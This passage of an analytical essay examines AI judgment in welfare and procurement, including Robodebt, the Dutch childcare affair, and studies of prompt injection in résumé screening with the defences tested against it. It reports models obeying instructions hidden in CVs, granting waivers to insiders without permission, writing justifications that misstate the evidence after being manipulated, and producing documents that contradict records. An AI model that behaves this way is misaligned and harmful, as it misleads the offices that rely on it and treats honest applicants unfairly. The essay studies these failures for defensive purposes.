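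The department wrote to an address that Amato had left in 2014. In September 2018 the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87, and she learned why from her accountant the following January. After she went to court in June 2019, the department asked her employer and her bank for records, and both replied within two weeks. The records showed that the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by a total of A$486.64 in two others. The department waived the A$1.48 and returned the money it had taken.

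Robodebt is weaker evidence for discretion than it first appears. The law already had a precise rule that based the benefit on a person's actual income in each fortnight. When the Department of Human Services applied that rule to the right facts, it found that it had paid Amato too little overall. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services used averaging anyway, because collecting the real figures for hundreds of thousands of people would have taken too much staff time.

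An AI agent could do much of that work cheaply by writing to employers, reading payslips and bank statements, noticing that two company names belong to the same café, and putting the fortnightly figures into the formula. This takes some judgment about evidence but none about how much a person deserves. In Amato's case, two requests for records were enough.

Averaging was also easier to defeat because it was crude. Every averaged debt had the same flaw, so when the Federal Court declared in Amato's case that averaged tax data couldn't establish a debt, it undermined all of them. If an AI agent had judged each file separately and been too harsh for a different reason each time, lawyers might have had to contest the debts one by one. The averaging scheme still lasted four years, partly because the department ignored the reasoning of tribunal members who rejected averaging, and the tribunal didn't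 publish their decisions.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that governments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, but not that they stop automating. It also called for more social workers and more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, so that claimants would have somebody to talk to.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

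Dutch parents who use registered childcare can get a benefit that covers much of the bill. The tax administration pays it in advance, and the parents pay the rest. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 90 per cent, and the parents have proof of paying only €500 of their €1,000 share. Under a proportional rule, the benefit would cover 90 per cent of the €9,500 they can account for, or €8,550, so they would repay €450.

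For years, the tax administration instead decided that parents who couldn't show they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit for that year. They would have had to repay the whole €9,000, twenty times as much. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed proportional repayment.

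Another cause of the affair was how the tax administration chose which families to check. It scored applications with a risk model, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The all-or-nothing repayment rule and the risk model need different remedies, though people often treat them as one failure of automation. If checks had been random, the repayment rule would still have ruined families who had lost a receipt. The risk model would still have singled out foreign parents if repayments had been proportional, but a typical mistake would have cost them hundreds of euros instead of thousands. Officials with discretion could have softened the repayment rule, but their discretion would not have made the selection fair, and might have made it less fair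 if they were also suspicious of foreign parents.

Officials did use judgment in some of these cases, often against the parents. Anti-fraud staff who suspected a childcare agency sometimes stopped payments to its customers as a group before establishing what each family had done. Officials could also deny a parent an ordinary repayment plan if they decided the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

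### Amsterdam's attempt at fairer checks

Amsterdam knew this history when it built Smart Check, a system for deciding which welfare applications needed further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on it in 2025. The city left out nationality and obvious substitutes for it, consulted outside experts and tested the system for bias. An early version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers reweighted the training data, and the difference largely disappeared in tests.

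In 2023 the city tried the system on new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also sent more applications for investigation than caseworkers did, without finding more problems, and the city abandoned it.

Smart Check was a conventional scoring model that only suggested whom to investigate, so it doesn't show how a language model would decide a claim. But it does show that a system can pass a fairness test on old cases and fail on new ones. Amsterdam learned this from a short pilot with a comparison group of caseworkers, but the Australian department didn't wait for that kind of evidence.

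### Caseworkers and scarce places

Human discretion in benefits also depends on things that have little to do with the claimant. Pokharel and Das studied homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, when caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offers more support but has fewer places. No formula governed the choice, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household to find the usual pattern, and counted every departure from it as an override. Some of these overrides may be ordinary decisions that the tree was too simple to predict.

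Caseworkers gave some households transitional housing when the tree predicted shelter, and sent others to shelter when it predicted transitional housing. A household's chance of getting transitional housing, the better option, depended partly on how many households had left each type of housing the week before. The odds of being sent to shelter instead were 19 per cent lower after a week in which about four more households than usual had left transitional housing, and 16 per cent higher after a week in which about six more than usual had left the shelters.

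Pokharel and Das also work out how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides. Suppose a caseworker has one left and expects one more case after today's. Overriding the usual choice for the next household has an even chance of giving it ten extra months of stable housing or no gain at all. Saving the override is therefore worth five months on average, so the caseworker should use it today only if today's household would gain more than five. Multiplying all the gains by a hundred would not change the decision, because it depends on how unequal the gains are. If a few households would gain far more than the rest, the caseworker should usually save the overrides for them.

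An AI agent wouldn't run out of time for difficult cases, and could compare everyone on the waiting list instead of judging whoever came in that day. But it couldn't create more housing, so it would still have to turn people away. Someone would also have to tell it whether to favour the household in the worst situation or the one that would benefit most.

### How models handle long files

An agent can make good exceptions only if it understands the case. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested a model on records from a large Canadian child welfare agency. When a family needs continuing help, the agency draws up a plan, which might call for a parent to learn to control his anger. Caseworkers then write notes on every visit and phone call. The researchers asked the model whether each of 6,031 notes on 100 families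 showed progress on the plan. One researcher answered the same question by hand and consulted two colleagues at the agency about unclear notes.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement – chance agreement)/(1 – chance agreement).

On cases that lasted up to 145 days, the model and the researcher agreed on 80 per cent of notes. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.604. Kappa fell to 0.402 on cases of 233 to 387 days and was 0.470 on the longest cases. The model's main fault was classifying notes as showing progress when the researcher found none. It did this for 27 per cent of the notes the researcher judged to show no progress in the shortest cases, and for 47 per cent in cases of 233 to 387 days.

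A better model would probably avoid some of these errors. The researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a 2024 model small enough to run on their own machines. It didn't recognise a hospital's initials or the local name for a psychiatric form. Removing names from the notes also made it harder to tell which parent had done what.

Other disagreements were about what counts as progress on a plan, and did not depend on the size of the model. One plan required the agency to engage separated parents in working with a family mediator. The parents were at odds, so the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them. Management might not count this as progress, because mediation wasn't the caseworker's job, or might count it, because caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. A stronger model could describe both views, but the agency would still have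 to choose between them. Long cases are also more likely to outgrow their plans. For example, a parent whose plan is to spend time with a child may be placed under house arrest, and the caseworker then has to deal with that even though the plan doesn't cover it.

### Agents that read and do nothing

The child welfare researchers gave their model a narrow question. Kozachek and Srivastava, whose simulated workplaces showed how much models differ, also tested what happens when staff leave the task open. They ran ten models 2,400 times in four settings: a city's participatory budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. The files contained problems for an agent to find, such as overdue reviews and groups that had received less than their share. An agent could find some of these problems only by comparing files.

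In 1,800 of the runs, the instructions set no task. The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. Of the 1,800 runs, 1.4 per cent ended with a document that contradicted the records, for example by giving a wrong budget figure. When the researchers asked for a summary of the files, the agents produced something in 86.0 per cent of runs but read the records in only half.

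More active models didn't always make fewer mistakes. In a later test, the researchers told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the planted problems in 87 per cent of its runs, far more often than the other models did, but wrote something that contradicted the records in 35 per cent.

None of the four settings involved deciding a benefit claim. The agents also had no way to ask a question, although they wrote that they needed an instruction in about a third of the open-ended runs. Current agents would probably do much more than these small or older models. But the results suggest that any benefits office could test an agent on old files with known mistakes and count how many it finds, misses and invents. Counting the misses matters because when an agent overlooks an unpaid entitlement, there is no wrong decision for anyone to complain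 about.

Some benefits offices already use language models to help prepare decisions. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that Nevada planned to have a Google system read transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and draft rulings for human referees to review. The system could shorten the wait for people without an income. But reviewers tend to follow a machine's recommendation, so they may well approve a draft that contains a mistake.

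### Discretion to refuse

Unless its instructions prevent it, an AI agent that can make an exception for a claimant who narrowly fails to qualify under the rules can also make one against somebody who does qualify. Arguments for AI judgment usually feature the first kind of claimant, whom a sensible decision-maker would help. In St. Louis and in the Dutch affair, people with discretion made both kinds of exception.

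Offices also learn much less about wrongful refusals than about wrongful payments. Suppose an agent wrongly pays 30 claims and wrongly refuses another 30. An audit of payments might find most of the wrongful payments. But if only one in five of those wrongly refused appeal, the office learns of just six wrongful refusals and may conclude that its agent is too generous. If it then makes the agent's instructions stricter, the agent will refuse more people who qualify.

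The one-in-five figure is invented, but many people in the Australian pilots didn't respond. Some never got the letter, and others thought their dealings with the office had ended long ago. Among those who did respond, some couldn't get payslips because the employer had closed or wouldn't help. A right to appeal does little for people who can't prove their case, and the Royal Commission had no doubt that some paid money they didn't owe because they were practically or psychologically unable to disprove the debt.

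AI could make it easier for claimants to argue their case. An agent can answer at any hour, explain a decision in the claimant's own language, and ask for a missing document instead of rejecting the claim. Claimants can also use a chatbot to write a better letter. But the people who struggled with the Australian online system are among the least likely to use one, and they may fall further behind if the agent responds better to well-presented cases.

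When a table sets benefit amounts, claimants don't have to argue for their money. Someone entitled to 312 euros doesn't have to seem honest, deserving or articulate to get it. An office could keep that protection by letting an AI agent gather evidence and propose payments above the table's amount, while giving it no power to pay less. A claimant who never answered a letter would then still get the 312 euros. The office would sometimes pay too much, and it would have to check the extra payments for favouritism.

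## Whether bidders and applicants can manipulate an AI evaluator

Under a lowest-bid rule, a clerk looks only at the price and the required documents, even if a firm adds fifty pages praising its engineers. An AI evaluator reads all fifty pages, because an office uses one to consider things the rule leaves out. Much of what the model reads therefore comes from a bidder who wants a particular answer. Through prompt injection, the bidder may even get the model to follow an instruction in the bid instead of assessing it.

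### Hidden text in real CVs

The best evidence of what applicants do comes from the recruitment company hireEZ. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs for text that software could read but a person could not see. They found such text in 2,030, or about 1 per cent. The rate was similar in a recent collection from a job-matching product (1.19 per cent) and in employers' applicant databases going back to 2019 (0.91 per cent).

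Over 90 per cent of the CVs with hidden text contained only lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, with no instructions to the model. The shares in the two collections suggest that only about 140 CVs, roughly one in 1,400, tried to tell a model what to do. Some applicants used hidden text to pad their qualifications in 2019, when the software they hoped to fool mostly matched keywords.

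In the employers' databases, the share of CVs containing prompt injections stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation. In the job-matching product, the number of these CVs kept growing even as their share fell, because more people applied.

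The 1 per cent figure is less certain than the sample size suggests. Zhang and colleagues call it a lower bound because their detector may miss some hidden text. But a manual check found deliberately hidden text in only about 86 per cent of the CVs the detector flagged, which would make the figure slightly too high. The researchers also read 100 CVs that two detectors had not flagged and found no hidden text. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent among unflagged CVs, so the overall rate could be anywhere from just under 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

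No one knows whether the hidden text got anyone an interview, because the data contained no hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to experiment on live systems. The rate may also be quite different in procurement, where a bidder has more to gain and more to lose from a single submission than someone who sends out a hundred CVs.

General-purpose detectors for prompt injection did badly on these CVs. In a test with 10,000 CVs, 100 of them manipulated, two detectors caught 7 and 5 per cent of the manipulated ones. A third caught 87 per cent, but it flagged nearly every CV. These detectors look for suspicious instructions, and a hidden list of programming languages looks like an ordinary one. Comparing the visible page with the text that the software extracts works much better, because it can reveal hidden text whatever the content. A quick version of this check took 1.35 seconds and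 cost a hundredth of a cent per CV, which any office can afford. The test somewhat favoured this method, since the 100 manipulated CVs were ones it had already caught.

The check does nothing about a false claim in plain view, or about an instruction that the applicant doesn't bother to hide.

### How far one sentence can move a candidate

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect under controlled conditions in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They made up ten CVs for an IT support job and asked a model to rank them, then added one sentence to one CV and asked again. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model how to treat them, and it added no new qualification.

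When all ten candidates had five years of experience, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the candidate up by about four places, whether the sentence was praise or an instruction. A candidate in a pool of equals starts, on average, between fifth and sixth place, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. GPT-4o-mini moved the candidate up only 0.6 places for praise but 2.4 places for an instruction.

The gain shrank as more candidates used the trick, because ten people can't all move up the ranking. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it had almost disappeared once eight in ten had added the sentence. The trick therefore helps a candidate most when few others use it. If it became common, it would stop changing the order much, but every applicant would have to use it to avoid falling behind. Milgrom and Roberts count this kind of waste among influence costs.

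In other rounds, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. That was true for three of the four combinations of model and sentence, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 and the instruction, the average gain was 4.2 places, slightly more than when candidates were equally qualified. The less experienced candidates rose by 6.5 places. If they would otherwise have filled the bottom five places, a typical one moved from eighth to first or second, ahead of candidates with twice the experience.

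Neither model is among today's best, and the candidates differed only in years of experience. Still, one sentence outweighed that difference, which was about the easiest one a model could have to detect.

### What the defences achieve

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested newer models and ways an office can protect them. They took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, including those for a backend engineer, a hospital operations manager and an orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, they generated a CV that met every requirement and no more. They then removed up to three required qualifications, or added up to three that the employer would like but didn't insist on. This gave 15 versions per job, or 210 CVs, whose order of quality the researchers knew in advance. People who worked in these fields agreed with the intended order in about 80 per cent of their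 judgments.

Four models with downloadable weights then assessed the CVs in six ways: a yes-or-no decision on shortlisting, a mark from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four.

The score out of 100 reflected changes in the CVs best. Removing three required qualifications lowered it in at least 13 of the 14 jobs with every model. The yes-or-no answers became less favourable in 12 of the 14 jobs with one model but in only two with another. One model lowered an engineer's average score from 72 to 59.5 but still recommended shortlisting the engineer every time. The checklists detected missing required evidence between 26 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An applicant who lacks a required qualification may therefore get through without trying to manipulate the evaluator.

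The order of the files also mattered. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when they read it second. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, the stronger CV won less than half the time when it came first. In groups of four, the strongest candidate was most likely to be picked when it came last. A bidder usually can't choose where its file is placed, but an official might be able to. An office can deal with this by running every order and averaging the results. Four files have only 24 possible orders, and Roy and colleagues ran them all.

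In the second half of the study, some CVs contained a request for a favourable decision. Without protection, the models complied about 96 per cent of the time. Roy and colleagues then added a warning that a CV is evidence and never a source of instructions, and had the software mark the candidate's text so the models could tell it apart from the employer's. Compliance fell below 6 per cent.

That result doesn't hold for every model. With the warning alone, no attempt succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved a great deal when the text was also marked. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying with the embedded requests even with both the warning and the marking. An office therefore can't assume that a defence that worked on another model will work on its own.

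The study also covered people inside the organisation, such as a recruiter who may assess candidates but may not waive a requirement. When such a user asked for an unqualified candidate to go through, the models complied 65 per cent of the time if they hadn't been told what each user was allowed to do. Stating the permissions reduced this to 6 per cent, and marking the user's request as well reduced it to 1 per cent. In this setup, the software identifies the logged-in user to the model, so the model doesn't have to rely on what the user claims.

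A model could get a perfect result on this test by refusing every request, but it would then be useless for legitimate exceptions. Roy and colleagues therefore also sent requests from administrators who did have permission, and three of the four models complied with all of them. Whether the administrator should have that power is a separate question about who controls the agent.

They also compared the models' decisions with their stated reasons in 2,191 cases where someone had tried to reverse a decision. The attempt succeeded in 93 cases, and in all 93 a new fault appeared in the justification. For instance, a model might record a missing qualification as present, or give reasons for rejection next to a decision to shortlist. Among the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, only 8 had such a fault.

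If a model shortlists a CV that lacks a required qualification, without permission to waive it, either its description of the CV is false or its decision contradicts that description. An office can check for both, and a second reader with the CV and the checklist could have found the problem in all 93 cases. This check would work much less well for a standard like "best value", where a model can raise a score from 70 to 80 without saying anything plainly false.

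Roy and colleagues used a fixed set of requests and didn't test people who change their approach after seeing it fail, so the remaining 6 per cent and 1 per cent apply only to attackers who don't adapt. Zhang and colleagues found only simple, readable attempts in real CVs and none of the mathematically tuned kind that researchers build, so most applicants who attempt manipulation may well be unsophisticated for now. A construction firm bidding for a large contract could afford to hire more skilled attackers.

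### Writing that a model likes

Bidders can also gain an advantage without breaking any rule if the evaluator favors a certain kind of prose. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were in wide use. They had several models write a new version of the summary at the top of each CV, based on the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one for the same person and chose the stronger.

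Bias here means the share of choices that go to the model's own text minus the share that go to the human text. After adjusting for features such as length and tone, it ranged from 67 to 82 per cent in the larger models. GPT-4o's bias of 82 per cent means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100.

Quality alone does not seem to explain the models' preference for their own summaries. Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to compare samples without knowing who had written them, and the models picked their own text even in cases where people preferred the human version. That is a small group of judges, but *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) also found that models tend to favour text from models. It used descriptions of products and academic papers, and counted only the preference that models showed beyond what people showed in blind comparisons.

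To test how this would affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues gave the evaluating model ten CVs, two for each of five people, and had it choose four. Each person had a human-written CV and a version with a summary written by the model. Across 24 occupations, the versions with the model's summary were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting.

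There is only weak evidence that AI evaluators favor text written by their own model. If they did, the problem would be worse, because applicants would have to guess which model the employer uses, and a leak of that information would be worth money. When models compared their own text with another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a re-analysis of the data behind *AI-AI Bias*, found no detectable preference for a model's own text. Applicants can probably get most of the advantage by using any competent chatbot. As more of them do so, the advantage should shrink, and those who still write for themselves will lose out.

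Xu and colleagues reduced the bias in two ways. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary lowered it from 82 to 61 per cent for GPT-4o, and from 79 to 30 per cent for LLaMA 3.3. Having GPT-4o vote with two much smaller models, which had little or no such bias, lowered it from 82 to 30 per cent.

Most of the vote's reduction in bias doesn't require the small models to be any good at judging CVs. If two coin tosses replaced them, both would go against GPT-4o a quarter of the time and outvote it, which alone would halve the bias to 41 per cent. An office that adds weak judges to its panel may therefore get a ranking that is less biased but also less accurate. Baxi and colleagues suggest relying less on free-form self-promotion in the first place. A tender could ask for the number of bridges built and their completion dates, which leaves little room for style.

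### Forged and invented evidence

Some applicants will send false documents. In August 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over US government contracts, punished a construction management company, Venergy, over altered accounts. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs had ended a contract with Venergy, which claimed about $4.23 million in damages. The department asked for about $1.84 million because the work was late.

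The department's expert couldn't reconcile Venergy's audited statements with information the department already had. In the statements for three years, someone had hidden the schedules that listed the company's contracts. The board concluded that the department would have had to defend against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million if it hadn't noticed. As a sanction, the board dismissed Venergy's damages claim, but it let the company's appeal against the termination and the department's own claim go ahead.

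The evidence that AI was involved is weak. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who was keen on the chatbot Grok would have had access to the relevant software account, but didn't know whether that person had changed the documents. The company hadn't contacted the former employee. The department alleged that somebody had made the changes manually.

The case mainly shows how an office can catch a forgery, whatever tool the forger used. The expert had other figures to compare with the statements. Jessica Tillipman, who works on procurement law at George Washington University, told the reporters that detection otherwise depends on whistleblowers or on something "so obviously bad that a human can detect it". She expects AI fraud to become harder to spot. An AI agent could compare every submission with tax records, company registers and earlier bids, which no office has the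 staff to do by hand. If it has only the bidder's documents, it probably won't be able to tell consistent forgeries from real accounts.

False material in legal filings is easy to look up. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* counts at least twenty public decisions from 2025 in US procurement disputes with signs of AI misuse, and none from earlier years. The tribunals imposed only two sanctions in 2025, but Moore and Hudson's *You Can’t Spell Sanction without “A” and “I”* reports that penalties are becoming more common. Bloomberg Government's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a firm seeking a cleaning contract worth up to $50 million cited four decisions that the Government Accountability Office couldn't find. The firm apologised for the errors. It lost because it had left out a required certification, which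 argument couldn't make up for.

Much of this is probably carelessness rather than fraud. A reader can expose an invented precedent in a minute, but it takes longer to expose an invented road project in another country. Rigid rules don't prevent forgery, since a clerk can accept a false certificate, but a rule depends on a handful of facts that the office can confirm with whoever issued the documents. An evaluator that gives credit for anything in fifty pages gives bidders many more places to lie, unless the office restricts it to claims that someone has confirmed.

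### Whether people are harder to fool

All this counts against AI evaluators only if people would do better. Bidders can bribe people, take them to lunch and remind them of old favours. In Posner and Saran's experiment, a sympathetic defendant influenced federal judges but not GPT-4o. People also have prejudices about prose. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters had little preference between unlabelled human and AI text, but they preferred text labelled as human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. An assessor who marks down a bid for sounding like a chatbot may be penalising someone who wrote it without AI.

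One clear advantage of human assessors is that they aren't copies of each other. Suppose one assessor in twenty would fall for a certain trick. A firm that tries it on twenty offices should expect it to work about once, and some of the other nineteen assessors may notice and report it. If all twenty offices use the same model with the same instructions, the trick will tend to work everywhere or nowhere. Even if only one trick in twenty works on the model, so that the average success rate is the same, a firm that finds it can use it on every office until somebody notices. An auditor who compares the offices won't find an outlier, because they will all make the same mistake.

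Repairs spread just as fast. HireEZ has built both of its researchers' detectors into its product, so employers who use it didn't have to train anyone. An office that has kept its files can also rerun old tenders through the repaired system and check whether any awards change.

But the office can't block the trick until someone discovers it, and the bidders it harms never see the winning document. The results for Nemotron-3-Ultra suggest that the office also has to test its defences again when the supplier replaces the model.

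### How low the remaining rate must be

A few successful manipulations may not matter much in hiring. If 10 of 1,000 applicants embed a request and 6 per cent of the requests succeed, the employer can expect less than one undeserved place on the shortlist, and an interviewer still meets that person. In a tender with three bidders, a single request with the same 6 per cent chance of success can decide who gets the contract.

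Suppose n equally good firms bid and one of them tries to manipulate the evaluator. Honestly, it would win with probability 1/n. If the attempt succeeds with probability s and otherwise changes nothing, its chance of winning goes up by

s × (1 – 1/n).

With three bidders and a success rate of 6 per cent, attempting manipulation raises a bidder's chance of winning by 4 percentage points. That is twice the extra share that investigated firms won in Italy when officials invited too few bidders. A success rate of 3 per cent would match the Italian figure, and 1 per cent would add about 0.7 of a point. So if at least one bidder tries in most tenders, a remaining rate of 3 per cent is as bad as a kind of favouritism that people already worry about. An office should want the rate below 1 per cent. Scoring weights limit the cost of each success, since a firm with undeserved quality points can charge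 only so much more than the lowest bid and still win.

Bidders will try less often if they expect to get caught. Suppose winning is worth V to a firm whose honest chance is p, the office catches a share d of attempts, and a firm that gets caught loses its bid and a further amount B from a ban on future contracts. An attempt doesn't pay if

s × (1 – p) × V < d × (p × V + B).

With V at €150,000, p at one third and s at 6 per cent, the left side is €6,000. If the firm risks only this bid, the office has to catch more than 12 per cent of attempts. If a ban would cost the firm another €250,000, catching more than 2 per cent is enough. A cheap check for hidden text combined with a substantial penalty may therefore do as much good as a more resistant model, at least against firms with future contracts to lose.

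If n independent attempts at manipulation all fail, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 3/n, so showing that it is below 1 per cent takes around 300 attempts without a success. The attempts should use real tender files, and the testers should be specialists who may revise their work and who earn a bonus for each award they change. They should also rewrite honest bids without changing any facts, to measure how much style affects the evaluation. A panel of procurement officers should judge the same files, because nobody has measured how often manipulated bids mislead them.

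Hiring platforms could answer part of the question sooner. A company like hireEZ could find out from its customers whether applicants who hid text in their applications got more interviews than similar applicants who didn't. In procurement, if paid specialists could change fewer than one in a hundred of an AI evaluator's awards, and at least as many of the officers' awards, manipulation would be a poor reason to keep AI evaluators out of tenders. If they could change one in ten of the AI's awards, an office would do better to withhold the bidders' prose from the model or keep taking the lowest valid bid.

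## Whether those who control an AI agent can capture it

A bidder can influence an AI evaluator only through the text it submits, but the people who run the evaluator can get the result they want without tricking it. They can choose a model that suits them, change its instructions, influence its training or set its answer aside. Roy and colleagues found that models, once told who has permission, usually refuse insiders who lack it, but the people who run the evaluator have permission.

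### Who buys the agent

An official's first chance to control an AI agent comes when choosing which model to buy. The official could try several models on last year's tenders and choose the one that most often ranks a friend's firm first. Models differ enough for this to work. In Vanderbilt's contract experiment, one model recommended breaking the contract every time and another hardly ever did. The trial would look like ordinary testing, and the official could truthfully say that the model had no instruction to favour anybody. Firms that lost later tenders would see only that the same model had judged everyone by the same criteria.

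Favouritism towards the supplier is easier to notice because rival suppliers have a reason to complain. But they can complain only if they know about the sale, so it matters whether the office held a competition.

British public bodies often buy AI without a competitive tender. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) counts more than 280 AI contracts, worth over £500 million, that they have signed without any competition since Labour came to power in 2024. They signed another 42 with only limited competition. The law didn't require a tender for 60 per cent of the contracts. A council, for example, has to hold one only for contracts above £207,720. More than a third were direct awards or had no published call for bids, including a £12 million Ministry of Defence contract for a military AI platform.

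Good Law Project is a campaigning organisation, and its figures come from a data firm, Sell to State, which counts contracts whose descriptions contain words such as "AI" or the name of a model. The largest deal pays two consultancies to train civil servants, so we can infer little about AI evaluators from the total. The American and Italian studies of procurement showed that a contract awarded without competition isn't proof of favouritism. But a direct award has no losing bidders, and it is usually losing bidders who expose a crooked award.

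Some arrangements with AI suppliers don't count as purchases. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that officials in Britain's technology department describe their partnerships with AI suppliers as "collaborations" rather than "procurement". A department may have good reasons to develop a tool jointly with its supplier, but it may later find that only the supplier can maintain the system and that it never compared the system with alternatives.

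### Who writes the instructions

When an office uses an AI agent, someone writes a page or two of instructions telling it what to look for. That person can favor a bidder, much as an official can by tailoring a specification. Bidders can read a specification before the award, but they may never see the agent's instructions. The instructions are also easier to change. Changing a procurement rule usually takes a published regulation, while anyone with the right password can add a sentence to the instructions and delete it two days later.

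In a public example from May 2025, the chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions from then on.

Users noticed within hours, because the new instruction affected answers about baseball. A corrupt official would be more careful. The official might add a sentence telling the agent that when two bids are close, it should give extra weight to experience with clay soils, which only one local firm has. This would not change the result of most tenders, and in the rest it would look like an ordinary engineering criterion.

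Suppose a sentence added to an AI agent's instructions raises a firm's share of awards from 20 to 25 per cent. An outsider who couldn't read the instructions would have to infer the change from the results. By the usual rule of thumb for sizing a trial, detecting it would take 16 × 0.2 × 0.8/0.05², or about 1,000 awards from before the change and another 1,000 from after it. An outsider with both versions of the instructions could find the new sentence in a minute.

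### Who trains the model

The supplier has influence that the office can't see or undo. Training shapes how a model uses judgment, and the large suppliers publish principles describing the behaviour they are aiming for. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own above those of the organisation that deploys the model, and the organisation's above the user's. An office therefore writes its prompt within limits that its supplier has set and can revise.

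Suppose two firms bid to repaint a school, and the cheaper one has a safety record that is poor but within the law. The office tells its AI agent to judge bids on price and quality, and gives no instruction about safety. A model trained to minimise harm may mark the cheaper firm down, while another supplier's model may not. Either result is defensible, but nobody at the office chose it. Bovens and Zouridis described software designers whose reading of a statute applied to every Dutch student, and a model supplier's reading of an office's instructions can apply to every school in several countries.

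The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models addresses capture more directly. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Training for this is sensible, and such a model might be less likely to help an official who wanted to turn procurement over to a party's friends. However, Anthropic, whose power the document limits, also wrote it and can revise it. Readers can compare published versions, but they can't tell from the text how far training succeeded.

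A model's supplier could also have a stake in who wins the contract. Companies that sell models often sell cloud computing and office software too, or depend on companies that do, and governments buy a lot of both. Nobody has shown that a supplier trained a model to favour its own products in tenders. A replay test that swaps the firms' names would probably catch a model that favoured a company by name, but it wouldn't catch one that had learned to favour a feature found only in one company's software, because the feature would still be in the bid after the swap.

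### Who can override it

Agents make mistakes, so any office that uses one needs someone who can overrule it. An official with this power can help a friend without tampering with the model. The official accepts the agent's ranking when the friend's firm comes first and overrules it, with a plausible explanation, when the friend's firm narrowly loses. The firm that the agent ranked first then has good reason to object, but it won't know this unless someone tells it about the ranking.

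Running the model again is also a kind of override, since its scores vary by chance. Suppose a friend's bid comes top in one run out of five. An official who may repeat the evaluation and keep whichever result they like has a chance of

1 – 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

of seeing the friend on top within ten runs. The file would then contain a real evaluation by an unaltered model, and only a record of the discarded runs would reveal what happened.

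### Albania's Diella

All these kinds of control come up in the case of Diella, the AI system that Albania made a government minister. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it using OpenAI technology supplied through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI to Combat Corruption in Procurement in Albania* (2025).

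On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would become minister for public procurement. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes Diella's task as assessing each submission independently and objectively. Rama said it would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". When the government presented Diella to parliament later that month, opposition members banged on their tables and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Fortune (2025) noted that the opposition didn't explain how it thought the government would use Diella to hide corruption.

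In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced a case against the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, the country's AI minister. They placed both under house arrest on suspicion of rigging AKSHI's tenders for a criminal group. *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025), a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network article carried by the Tirana Times, sets out the allegations.

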